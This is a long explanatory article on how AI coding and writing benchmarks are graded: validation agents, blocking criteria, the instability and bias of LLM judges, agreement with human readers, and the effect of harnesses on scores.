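Senior SWE-Bench therefore has a second agent, the validation agent, write tests after the first agent finishes. An expert prepares a recipe in advance, such as creating a multi-step evaluation and checking that the steps run in order and that Harbor combines their scores correctly. The validation agent reads the submitted code to find which folder name it uses, then writes a test script that applies the recipe to that code. A model reviews the script and can send it back for changes. The final script runs like any other test, and no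 model decides the result. Harbor's older single-step evaluations already have a fixed interface, so an ordinary test written in advance checks that they still work.

Ehrenberg also limits what such tests may check when the prompt leaves so much open. They can check the behavior requested in the prompt and established conventions of the codebase that affect how it works, such as using the existing login system instead of adding another. They can also check good practice with no reasonable alternative. For example, a program that might return 20 million records has to split them into pages, even if nobody asked for that.

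Cognition's tool for FrontierCode, mutagent, has a language model adjust existing tests, or the code around them, to fit the names and error messages in the submission. The tests then run as usual.

Both methods reduce false negatives, but the model that writes or adapts the tests may make mistakes. Ehrenberg's team first assumed that a strong coding agent could write the tests from a single prompt, but it went wrong in many different ways. Snorkel AI now runs the validation agent three times on each task's reference solution and three times on unchanged code, and rejects the task if the agent can't reliably tell them apart. Three attempts can still miss an unreliable validator, since one that wrongly fails good code 20% of the time has about a 51% chance of approving the reference solution on all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The team also tries other valid solutions, which is a better way to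 find tests that depend on the reference solution's choices.

### Why owners judge quality as well

Tests show how a program behaves, but maintainers also have to work with its code. Cognition cites METR's finding that maintainers would reject many patches that pass tests. It argues that correctness has become a minimum requirement as AI writes more of the code companies use, so a test suite should now also assess whether the code is good.

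Grading code for quality as well as correctness can change which model looks better. Senior SWE-Bench reports a basic solve rate, which counts solutions that pass all the tests, and a "tasteful" solve rate, which counts those that also meet its quality rules. In results that Snorkel AI posted in late 2026, Gemini 4 Argon at medium effort had a basic rate of 56.4%, compared with 36.8% for GPT-5.6 Terra at high effort. Their tasteful rates were almost equal, at 27.7% and 27.4%. About three quarters of Terra's working solutions met the quality rules, compared with about half of Argon's. On these figures, a team that reads and maintains its agents' code might reasonably choose Terra if it trusts the quality rules.

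Human reviewers, the obvious people to apply such rules, disagree with one another. METR also asked its maintainers to estimate how close each patch was to being fit to merge. On average, they rated the human patches 90% of the way there, but they accepted only 68% of them. Many of the rejected patches must have been close to acceptable, and another reviewer, or the same one on another day, might have accepted them.

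METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. This reduced the average gap between test results and maintainers' decisions from 35 percentage points to 24. The adjustment assumes that reviewers are roughly as inconsistent with AI patches as with human ones.

Paying maintainers to read every submission is expensive, so suite owners usually have a language model apply the rubric. The model receives the patch, a criterion in plain words, and often the reference solution or the surrounding code. It returns a score, which the grading program compares with a cutoff. Model judges have biases, which matter more when they grade prose.

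### How FrontierCode arrives at a score

For the first version of FrontierCode, released in June 2026, the maintainers who wrote the tasks also defined what would make a solution mergeable in their projects, 36 in all. They could attach a different grading method to each criterion:

- Hidden tests check the program's behavior, and ordinary commands check that it builds and follows the project's formatting rules.
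- The grader runs the agent's own new tests on the old code, where they have to fail. A test that passes on broken code hasn't detected the fault.
- Automatic limits cover which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change.
- A language model judges matters such as readability and the project's conventions.

The maintainer also marks each criterion as blocking, meaning that failing it would stop a merge, or non-blocking. A submission that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, it passes, and its score is the combined weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all criteria.

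Here is how that might work for an invented submission to the bookshop.

| Criterion | Blocking? | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names with commas or quotation marks export correctly | Yes | 4 | Met |
| The shop's existing tests still pass | Yes | 2 | Met |
| The patch changes only the export code | Yes | 1 | Met |
| The agent's new test fails on the old code | No | 1 | Met |
| The patch uses the shop's own text-formatting function | No | 2 | Not met |

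The submission meets every blocking criterion and earns 8 of 10 points, so it scores 80%. If the agent had also tidied up an unrelated file, it would lose one point by weight and score 70%, but the criterion against changing unrelated files is blocking, so the score would be zero. If the agent makes this mistake in one attempt out of five and otherwise does the same work, its average score is 64% and its pass rate is 80%.

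Cognition runs each model five times at every effort level and reports its average score at the best level. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra second with 42.8%. Since a passing attempt can't earn more than 100%, Opus 5.5 must have met all the blocking criteria in at least 45.5% of its attempts. The true share could be much higher if its passing solutions lost many points for quality. Cognition therefore defines the pass rate as a separate measure, but readers may see only one of the two. For instance, the chart in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* shows scores for the previous version without pass rates.

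An example from the first version shows what a blocking criterion can add to tests, and why people might object to it. The agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` in a C++ project and use it for every warning. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output can't detect the difference. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each one. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is a reason not to merge, so the solution scores zero.

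The concern is sensible, but another maintainer might have pointed out the problem, waited two minutes for a correction and merged the code. A score of zero suits a buyer who wants to merge an agent's work without reading it, but for someone who reviews every change, it makes a nearly finished solution look no better than code that doesn't run.

Cognition tries to find bad criteria before they affect a score. Each task's author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong solution, then writes an unusual but valid one to see if the grader rejects it. The author also has to write four solutions of varying quality to check that their scores spread across the range. A Cognition researcher reviews every task.

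Cognition makes two different claims about the result of this work. Near the top of its announcement, it says FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Further down, it says FrontierCode makes 81% fewer misclassification errors, which include false negatives, than "other leading benchmarks". Outsiders can't test either claim because Cognition keeps the tasks private.

Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria per task. Many of them concern thoroughness, meaning requirements an agent should infer without being told. If a prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. Cognition also audited the reference solutions more closely and often found unusual cases that the projects' own code didn't handle. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, up from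 60% in the first version. The standard may therefore be stricter than "mergeable", since the maintainers did merge the originals. That is useful for measuring progress among strong models, but a buyer can't take 45.5% as the share of an agent's work that a typical project would accept.

### What happened when Luu regraded the same code

Snorkel AI publishes half of Senior SWE-Bench's tasks along with models' solutions, which let Dan Luu examine the quality rules and have the same solutions graded again. Nobody outside Cognition can do this with FrontierCode.

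The home page of Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* lists six conditions for a tasteful solution. The solution must pass the fixed tests and the validation agent's tests, score above 0.5 on a rubric for the task, and be less than twice the length of the reference solution. It must also score more than 2 out of 5 both for following the codebase's practices and for taste relative to the reference. Ehrenberg compares the taste cutoff to requiring anything better than a D, and says a surprising number of solutions still miss it.

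Luu objects to these cutoffs because a tiny difference can decide whether a solution passes. On a task to speed up a document manager, the reference solution is 61 lines long, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, passed with 121. It would have failed with 122, exactly twice the reference length.

The rule is even harsher when the reference is short. In a task from the web analytics program Plausible, the correct fix replaces one line. The grader counts this as two lines, one deleted and one added, so a tasteful solution can have at most three changed lines. Opus 4.8 passed. Opus 4.7 failed, though its code looks to Luu the same as the reference except that it spread the new expression over four lines to make it easier to read. Claude Fable 5 also failed, with a fix in a different file. Luu thinks a reviewer could reasonably reject that fix for changing too much, but not for its length.

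Luu suggests a gradual penalty instead. If R is the length of the reference and N the length of the submission, the formula 2R/(R+N) gives 1 when they are equal and falls smoothly as the submission grows. GLM-5.2's 121 lines would score 0.670, and 122 lines would score 0.667. Luu admits that this formula is arbitrary, but so is a cutoff at twice the length, and the cutoff discards more information.

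Luu then tested the grader by having a coding agent regrade the published solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 ten times each, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the agent had identified as the original grader. The code stayed the same, but the verdict on taste differed from the official one 23% of the time. Most of the instability came from the comparison with the reference solution, where the verdict flipped in 32% of cases. The verdict on codebase practices flipped in 5%, and the verdict on the task's rubric in 3%. The overall figure is lower than 32% because a solution that has already failed one condition stays failed even if the verdict on another flips.

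If the most common verdict for each solution is the right one, the official results were wrong 21% of the time. Errors like these tend to hide real differences between models. If a grader fails 21% of correct solutions and passes 21% of incorrect ones for both models, a true gap of 10 percentage points will shrink to about 6 on average. Random errors can also create a gap between two equally good models.

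Luu also replaced the grader with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the number of tasteful solutions fell by more than half for both models. He doesn't claim to know which grader is more accurate. The two graders might still agree on which model is better, since the number fell for both. But the percentage of solutions rated tasteful depends heavily on the grader, so percentages from different graders can't be compared.

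Snorkel AI's Ehrenberg had acknowledged in July 2026 that the validation agent, the taste judge and the rubrics all make grading less repeatable, and called this a deliberate trade for more realistic prompts. According to the company's results page, grading now averages the scores of two judges, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and uses cutoffs calibrated against human reviewers. Luu's agent had found only Sonnet, so the second judge may have been added later. Averaging should make the scores steadier and less dependent on one model's preferences. But the cutoffs and the length rule remain, and regrading a solution near a cutoff can still change whether it passes.

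None of this refutes the case for judging quality. METR's maintainers also disagreed with many of their own projects' decisions, so a model that changes its verdict 23% of the time isn't obviously less consistent than they are. Because people are inconsistent too, a suite needs to measure how consistent its grader is, whether human or model. This takes fairly little work, because the code already exists and only the grading has to be repeated. An owner could grade a sample of solutions ten times, publish how often the verdict changes, and report the tests-only result separately, as Snorkel AI already does with its basic solve rate.

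## Grading writing

When graders disagree about whether code is well written, the owner of a suite can still report whether it passes the tests. Every's *We Tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Writing and Editing* (2025) points out that writing has no "Does it compile?" and that two editors may disagree about what "better" means. Graders can judge an essay only by its effect on readers, because there is no exported file to check.

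Software can still check a few things about a text. Willison's example suite for haiku tests whether a model replies with exactly three non-empty lines, but any text with three non-empty lines would pass that check. Surge AI, which supplies human ratings of AI output, gives the example of an eight-line poem about the moon. A grader can confirm that the text is a poem, has eight lines and is about the moon without learning whether it is good.

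Such checks are still useful to a publisher. In Every's *Vibe Check* of Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), a tester asked for a hotel recommendation of at most 1,000 words and got 1,288. Another brief allowed eight to 12 quotes, and the model supplied 43. Of 27 quotes that the team could check on one task, five weren't in the source. A program can count words and search a source for a quotation, so editors don't have to. But the results should stay separate from any score for quality. Claude Opus 5 kept within every limit on the same tasks, but that doesn't show that its prose is better. *NC Bench*, a suite from the writing-software company Novelcrafter, has separate categories for creative writing and instruction following.

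### Points, preferences and edits

To grade quality, owners give points on a rubric, ask readers to choose between two texts, or measure how much editing a draft needs.

A rubric for a product announcement might give four points for accuracy, three for a clear opening and three for house style. It shows where a draft lost points, and the owner can score a new model without rescoring the old ones. But seven out of ten for originality has no fixed meaning, and strong models often end up with nearly the same total. In Lech Mazur's public writing benchmark, each model writes 500 short stories that must each include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a motivation. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, the benchmark scored 50 models from 0 to 10 until August 2025, then switched to comparing stories in pairs. The new ratings can't be combined with the old scores, so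 Epoch stopped updating its table.

In a blind pairwise comparison, a reader sees two texts written to the same brief, without the models' names, and picks one. Most people find this easier than giving each text a score. For its Hemingway-bench, Surge AI had screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other professionals make more than 5,000 such comparisons, on tasks that ranged from emails to a landlord to verse in the style of the 1950s Beat poets. The votes show which text readers prefer, but not whether either is good enough to publish.

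Editing effort is how much a person must change before publishing. If an editor cuts 120 words from an 800-word draft and adds 60, the changes come to 22.5% of its length. Counting words misses some of the work, because an invented quote may be a dozen words long but take half an hour to investigate. Time is usually the better measure for a publisher. An editor who has already revised one model's version of an article will revise the next version faster, so the order of the models should vary between editors.

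Readers may prefer one model's writing even when another model's drafts are easier to edit. In Every's *Vibe Check* of GPT-5.5 (April 2026), staff writer Katie Parrott noticed "AI smell" in the model's over-smoothed transitions and thought Opus 4.7 could be better at punchy framing. She moved her writing to GPT-5.5 anyway, partly because its drafts had a clearer structure and felt easier to revise. In June, Every's *Vibe Check* of Claude Fable 5 praised the model's judgment but reported that Parrott found it too slow for drafting. A blind comparison of finished texts would not measure ease of revision or drafting speed.

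### Putting an in-house test together

According to Every's Fable 5.1 review, the tasks in the company's writing bench are ordinary editorial jobs, such as writing an introduction, filling in a missing section of an essay or composing a post for X. In one task, the model gets an Every essay called "After Automation" and has to write a missing passage that defines AI slop. The rest of the essay provides source material and a voice to match. Graders can also check the passage against it, for example to see whether the model used the essay's details or made up new ones.

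Fable 5.1 outscored every earlier model on the missing passage. On the X post, it beat only Claude Sonnet 5, while GPT-5.6 Sol beat every Anthropic model. Every explains that Anthropic's models tend to extend an argument and OpenAI's tend to compress it. An average over the whole suite would depend on how many tasks of each kind Every included, so someone who writes essays should look at different task scores from someone who writes social media posts.

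The owner also has to decide whether to give the model a house style guide. The test measures how well the model follows the guide if it has one, and otherwise how close its default style is to the house style. Every checks texts for "AI tells", the stock phrasings that make prose sound machine-written, and measures their reading level. Fable 5.1's texts had the fewest tells and read at a seventh-grade level, two grades below Sol's. Reading level is easy to measure, but the usual formulas rely on the length of words and sentences, so a paragraph with no substance can get the same grade as a clear one.

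A model's drafts from the same prompt vary, just as its attempts at a coding task do. The public EQ-Bench creative writing test collects three drafts for each of 32 prompts. The effort level should stay the same across drafts, because it can change their length as well as their quality. Fable 5.1's version of one introduction was 805 words at medium effort and 657 at extra-high.

Someone who won't be voting should then remove the models' names and shuffle the drafts. When Every tested Fable 5.1, it labeled the model "Model X", perhaps to keep readers from knowing what they were reading, or perhaps just because Anthropic hadn't released it yet. Even without names, a reader who uses Claude every day may recognize its style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had trained writers and general readers compare literary excerpts blind, and examined whether their quality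 judgments were related to how detectable the AI text was. An in-house test can include a simpler check by asking readers, after they vote, to guess which model wrote each draft. If they often guess correctly, the test wasn't really blind.

Every also tests models as editors. It had them edit 20 old drafts and compared the results with the edits that its editor in chief, Kate Lee, had made. Fable 5.1 found Lee's exact edits about as often as Opus 5 did, in less than half the time, but discarded about half of them before presenting its work. Opus 5 kept most of its edits, and Sol kept nearly all. Because the test scores models against Lee's edits, a different edit that improves the sentence just as much gets no credit. This limitation matters less to Every, which wants a tool that edits like Lee.

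Outsiders can't repeat the writing bench. The review has "TK", a journalist's placeholder for a fact to be added later, where the number of tasks should be. Every also doesn't state how many drafts each model wrote, who scored them or what rubric they used. In 2025 it described its writing tests as the ones it uses to choose a model, not as objective measures. The results are useful as advice from experienced colleagues, but they can't show whether a narrow lead is more than luck.

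### From votes to ratings

To rank several models from pairwise votes, owners usually convert the votes to Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the predicted chance that a reader prefers A's text is:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If the ratings are equal, A is expected to win 50% of comparisons, and if A leads by 400 points, about 91%. The owner rearranges the formula to calculate A's lead from the votes as 400 × log10(A's wins ÷ B's wins). If readers prefer A's text in 60 out of 100 comparisons, A's lead is 400 × log10(60/40), or about 70 points.

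With 100 votes, the 95% range around a 60% win rate is roughly 50.4% to 69.6%, which converts to a lead of 3 to 144 points. A is probably better on these briefs, but it could be barely better or far better. If ten readers all voted on the same ten pairs of texts, the uncertainty would probably be larger, as it is with repeated attempts at one coding task.

When there are many models, software usually fits a Bradley-Terry model. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains the procedure for its fiction test, FictionBench. Each model gets a strength, written γ, and the chance that A beats B is γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B). The software picks the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. Setting γ to 10^(R/400) turns this into the Elo formula above. The researchers gave their baseline model a rating of 1,000 and used 280 comparisons for each pair of models. With that many votes, a 60% win rate would put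 the lead between about 30 and 113 points.

Only the differences between ratings on the same leaderboard are meaningful, so a 1,200 on one can't be compared with a 1,200 on another. Ratings should also come with their uncertainty. EQ-Bench's emotional intelligence leaderboard shows a 95% interval with each rating, and an in-house table could easily do the same.

The formula assumes that a model has one strength for every kind of writing, which Every's results contradict. Suppose, for example, that Fable 5.1 wins 70% of comparisons against Sol on essay passages and loses 70% on X posts. A suite with equal numbers of each would rate the two models equally. If four fifths of the tasks were essay passages, Fable would win 62% of comparisons and lead by 85 rating points, although neither model had changed. Separate ratings for each kind of writing avoid this problem.

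### Biases of model judges

As with code, many writing suites use a language model as the judge. In EQ-Bench's creative writing test, a Claude Sonnet model compares texts on nine criteria and marks the strength of each preference with up to five plus signs. Such a judge may grade the same text differently a second time, as Luu found with code. It may also have biases that repeated grading won't remove.

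The order of the texts can affect a model judge's verdict. *Judging the Judges* tested 15 model judges in more than 150,000 evaluations of general questions and software tasks. The effect of order was more than random noise, varied between judges and depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers. If a judge picks the first of two equally good texts 60% of the time, an owner who always puts the new model's text first will give that model a false lead of about 70 Elo points. The remedy is to run every comparison twice, with the order swapped, and count a split verdict as a tie.

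Judges also tend to favor longer texts. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues) separates a text's win rate into desirability, which includes correctness and doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. Human voters can have a similar bias. On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMSYS, the public votes between anonymous answers. When LMSYS (2024) adjusted the ranking for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

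The simplest way to control length is to set a word limit in the brief and enforce it. Another is to compare only texts of similar length, as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does with 263 pairs of creative texts. Owners who can't do either can add a term for the difference in length to the rating formula and estimate its effect from the votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a public ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Such adjustments can go too far, because a writer who uses an extra 200 words well deserves some credit for them. In FictionBench, the judge's prompt just includes a reminder that longer, over-complicated stories aren't necessarily better. A reminder is easy to add, but the owner should check whether it works.

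A judge may also favor text from its own model family. Yau (2026), in *The Complete LLM Leaderboard*, used Claude Fable 5 to grade a personal suite of 28 workplace tasks, and disclosed that Fable gave its own answers 9.3 out of 10 and those of the other models it judged 8.6 to 8.7. That could be favoritism, or Fable's answers could have been better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple comparisons can confuse the two.

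To test whether a judge favors its own model family's texts, researchers compare its verdicts on those texts with other judges' verdicts. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with medical answers. Judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places closer to first than other judges did, with a 95% range of 1.23 to 1.31. When the researchers removed the rubric and asked only for an overall ranking, seven of the eight judges still favored their own answers.

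Other studies found much less bias in judges toward their own models. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made a similar comparison for written feedback on fiction. The Gemma judge gave its own family a win rate 3.8 points higher than the other judges did, and the LLaMA judge's was 2.6 points higher, but the Qwen judge's was 2.8 points lower. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detected no special preference for a judge's own model. It also cites a study of 20 judges comparing texts of equal quality, in which eight favored their own writing and nine were biased against it. A test suite's owner can't infer the size of this bias, or even its direction, from someone else's experiment.

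The usual remedy is to use judges from several labs and exclude any judge whose model family wrote one of the texts. This reduces biases that differ between labs but not those they share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites evidence that model judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. An editor may want less predictable text, such as an argument or image that is new to readers, and judges from three labs could agree on how to score it and all be wrong.

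Biased judges can still produce an accurate ranking. *Correct Looks Better* had models judge pairs of free-form responses to five benchmarks with known answers. The resulting rankings correlated above 0.9 with rankings by accuracy, and style and judge bias had only minor effects. This is reassuring for factual writing. For essays and short stories, there is no accuracy ranking to check the judges against, so the owner needs human readers.

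### Checking the judge against readers

Surge AI reports that EQ-Bench's model judge agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. In one example, a user asked for a short story about going from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Surge's readers unanimously preferred Gemini 3 Flash's story to the other one. One reader counted four metaphors in the other story's first five sentences and called it "excessive to the point of parody". The judge scored that story higher on seven of its nine criteria, including coherence.

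Surge has a rival leaderboard to promote, and "as little as" suggests that 43% was the worst result it found, not the average. But independent research also gives reason for doubt. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) combined five datasets into 4,729 judgments of writing quality, and leading models of the time barely beat random guessing. A model trained to judge writing got 74% right. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) tested how well five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could find certain expressions in a text. Their F1 scores, out of 100, were above 40 for expressions that people considered original but below 20 for ones that didn't work in context. A publisher that wants a judge to catch bad sentences therefore has particular reason to be careful.

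These judges are at least a year old, and newer or specially trained ones may do better. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% agreement for its own judge on a public test of paired stories, compared with 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The stories in that test come from Reddit, so a high score may measure agreement with popular taste more than with a professional editor's.

No judge can agree fully with experts who disagree among themselves, so a model judge's agreement with experts is best compared with the experts' agreement with each other. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) discusses a study in which three early models' assessments of stories barely correlated with experts' assessments. The experts' agreement with each other was only 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts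 compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts for each pair. The model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, which is quite good given that two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. The sample was small, and the 95% range for the judge's figure runs from 54% to 80%.

Disagreement with readers can also reveal a badly written rubric. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two model judges with experts on 320 summaries. Agreement was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but negative for fluency, at −0.42 for one judge and −0.11 for the other. The researchers suspect the cause was their fluency rubric, which asked for text without formatting problems. Every summary was in lowercase, so a judge could follow the rubric correctly and still mark down prose that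 the experts found fluent.

For a private suite, two or three editors could vote blind on about 100 of the pairs that the model has judged. The owner can then compare, for each kind of writing, how often the model agrees with an editor and how often the editors agree with each other. It helps if the editors discuss some practice examples first. The 263 creative pairs mentioned earlier come from a project in which 11 professional evaluators spent eight hours learning a common way to score creativity, style and emotional resonance. Such training can raise agreement partly by teaching people to apply the same taste, which would be a problem in a study of readers in general but is what a publisher with a house style wants.

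## Separating the model from the software around it

Even with well-chosen tasks and a reliable grader, a suite measures a model and its harness together. Gorinova and colleagues list nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 in the public Terminal-Bench results. The lowest score, 58.0%, comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, and the highest, 79.8%, from ForgeCode, another company's harness. But Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and found that switching harness usually changed about as many results as running the same harness again. Someone who sees one app score seven points above another needs to know which of these two findings is closer to their own case.

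### What the harness contributes

A capable model can lose points because of a fault or restriction in the system prompt, the tools, or the rules for shortening a long conversation and ending an attempt.

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) measured some of these effects separately. They built a harness with parts they could switch off one at a time, and used it to run two open-weight models on 107 medical tasks. One part summarizes old steps when the conversation nears a limit, set at about 65,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Without summaries, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on web browser tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, because the conversation outgrew the limit in 67 of 72 attempts. Another part keeps a written plan in front of the model. Removing it cut GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on the browser tasks from 18% to roughly zero, but made no clear difference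 to Qwen's.

The researchers also tried hiding the tools behind a search function. The models would find the right tool and call it by name, but the harness rejected the call because it required a separate command. This happened in 95 of Qwen's 96 attempts at clinical calculations. Qwen succeeded as often as before but used three times as many tokens.

Small details of the setup can also affect results. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a command line as its only tool, stops any command after 30 seconds by default, so a model has to run slow tests in the background. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that two other harnesses, Pi and OpenCode, gave agents one copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, while the grader used another. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy, the grader then crashed, and the attempt counted as a failure.

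A harness can also affect whether the agent delivers an answer. Wang and colleagues compared five released harnesses on clinical calculations and on questions about long patient histories. With the same model, the share of attempts that produced an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On the questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A low score can therefore result from missing answers rather than poor reasoning by the model.

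### Writing a score as a sum

It helps to write the result of one attempt as a sum:

result = average + task + model + harness + (model × harness) + chance

The task term is positive for easy tasks and negative for hard ones. The model and harness terms measure how much each raises or lowers scores on average. The model × harness term, called the interaction, measures how much better or worse a specific pair scores than those two terms predict. The chance term covers variation between reruns of the same model, harness and task. Suppose the average score is 60%, a model usually adds five points and a harness usually adds two. Without an interaction, the pair would score 67%. If it scores 72% over many reruns, the interaction is five points.

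When two configurations attempt the same tasks, the task term cancels out of the difference between their scores. What remains in that difference depends on which configurations are compared.

| Comparison | What the difference in scores contains |
|---|---|
| One model in two harnesses | The harness effect for that model, plus chance |
| Two models in one harness | The model effect in that harness, plus chance |
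| Two apps | The model effect, the harness effect and each model's fit with its harness, plus chance |
| Every model in every harness, with reruns | Enough information to estimate each term separately |

Testing one model in two harnesses can't show that one harness is better in general, because the other might work better with a different model. Comparing two apps can show which one to buy, but not whether the model or the software caused the difference in results.

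The sum also treats a harness as equally helpful on every kind of task. If it helps with some kinds and hurts with others, the sum counts those differences as chance unless the owner reports each kind separately.

### Two models in their makers' harnesses and in a shared one

Arjmandi tested two models this way in August 2026 and published revised results in September. The study's private suite has 256 tasks: the 179 repository tasks described earlier and 77 programming contest problems, chosen to postdate the models' training. Arjmandi selected 80 of the 256 for the main comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task twice in Anthropic's agent kit and twice in deepagents, a harness that works with models from several companies. GPT-5.5 did the same in OpenAI's Codex kit and in deepagents.

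| Model | Maker's harness | deepagents | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points (−4.4 to +6.9) |

Each of the four scores has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The two differences have somewhat narrower intervals because they compare results task by task. Neither difference shows that a maker's harness helps or hurts its model, but they don't show that the harnesses are equally good either, since the Opus interval runs from a loss of ten points to a gain of seven.

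In the same table, GPT-5.5 leads Opus by 6.8 points (55.6 − 48.8) when each model runs in its maker's harness, which is close to comparing the apps, and by 4.4 points (54.4 − 50.0) when both run in the shared harness. The lead is larger between the apps because GPT-5.5 did slightly better in its maker's harness and Opus did slightly worse. That 2.4-point difference, about a third of the gap between the apps, may come from the software, but it could also be chance, because Arjmandi tested whether the effect of the maker's harness differed between the two companies and detected no difference.

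The comparison is imperfect because the Codex kit ran on machines with half as much memory as the others, and Arjmandi switched off both makers' approval and security layers, which customers would normally have.

#### How the choice of tasks enlarged the gap

To pick the 80 tasks, Arjmandi ran all 256 once with each model in its maker's harness. GPT-5.5 passed 58.2% and Opus 54.3%, a gap of 3.9 points. Their results differed on only 24 tasks, and the two pass rates imply that GPT-5.5 passed 17 of those and Opus passed the other seven. Arjmandi kept all 24, then added 28 tasks that both models had passed and 28 that both had failed.

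This is a sensible way to save money, because tasks that both systems pass or both fail reveal little about the difference between them. But it raised the share of disagreements from 9.4% of tasks to 30%. Using only the results of that first run, GPT-5.5 would lead by ten tasks, or 12.5 points, on the 80 chosen tasks. That is more than three times its lead in points on the full suite, even though no results had changed.

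When Arjmandi ran the 80 tasks again, the lead was 6.8 points instead of 12.5, probably because some of the original disagreements were due to chance. Even 6.8 points is likely too high for the full suite of 256 tasks. If the whole lead came from the 24 disputed tasks, it would be about two points across the full suite.

The selection of these 80 tasks may also have made the effect of switching harness look larger than it would on ordinary work. On tasks where two strong systems get different results, any small change can probably alter the outcome.

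#### Opposite effects that nearly cancel

The small overall difference for Opus conceals two larger ones. On the 61 repository tasks, it passed 37.7% in Anthropic's harness and 46.7% in deepagents, a deficit of 9.0 points. On the 19 contest problems, it passed 84.2% and 60.5%, a lead of 23.7 points. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of tasks:

(61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) ÷ 80 ≈ −1.2 points

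The two effects would cancel exactly if contest problems made up 27.5% of the tasks. They make up 24% of the 80 chosen tasks and 30% of the full suite. If the same effects held throughout, Anthropic's harness would be slightly behind on the 80 tasks and slightly ahead on the full suite.

Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the results, and treats the pattern as a hypothesis for a new study to test. The interval for the contest problems runs from +2.6 to +44.7 points, so the size of that lead is very uncertain. GPT-5.5 showed no such reversal. It solved every contest problem in both harnesses and scored 1.6 points higher on repository tasks in Codex, a difference chance could easily explain. Still, a team that mainly repairs existing code would do better to look at the repository results than at an average that includes contest problems.

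Users would also notice a difference in speed that the pass rates don't show. With Opus, deepagents reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 attempts, while Anthropic's harness reached it once. Eleven of those 32 had already produced passing code, which is partly why the pass rates are so close. Among the attempts that finished, the median time was about six and a half minutes in Anthropic's harness and ten in deepagents.

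### A rerun as the yardstick

Arjmandi's study covers two models. In an October 2026 study, Liu and Han ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They also reran configurations to measure how much results varied by chance. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted the other 447.

On the hard tasks, each of the three harnesses scored highest with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for highest with the seventh. Averaged over the models, the harnesses' scores were within 1.5 points of each other.

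The researchers also counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail, or the reverse, between two runs. On the hard tasks, typically 13% of results changed after a rerun, 13% after a switch of harness, and 26% after a switch of model. After a switch of harness, a model also edited nearly the same files as it did in a rerun, while a different model in the same harness more often edited different ones.

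The largest exceptions pointed in opposite directions. On the 447 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B passed 70.1% in OpenCode, compared with 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han traced much of this to replies that hit the length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue after such replies, but OpenCode didn't. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and repeated the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This supports their explanation, though the improvement could still be due to chance.

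OpenCode did best with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It passed 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of its two runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, so OpenCode led by an average of 14 points. On the larger set of tasks, the two harnesses were less than two points apart with this model. The 14-point lead probably overstates the effect, because it is the biggest difference among 21 comparisons on a small set of tasks. The eight- and nine-point deficits with Qwen are better established, because they come from ten times as many tasks and have a plausible cause.

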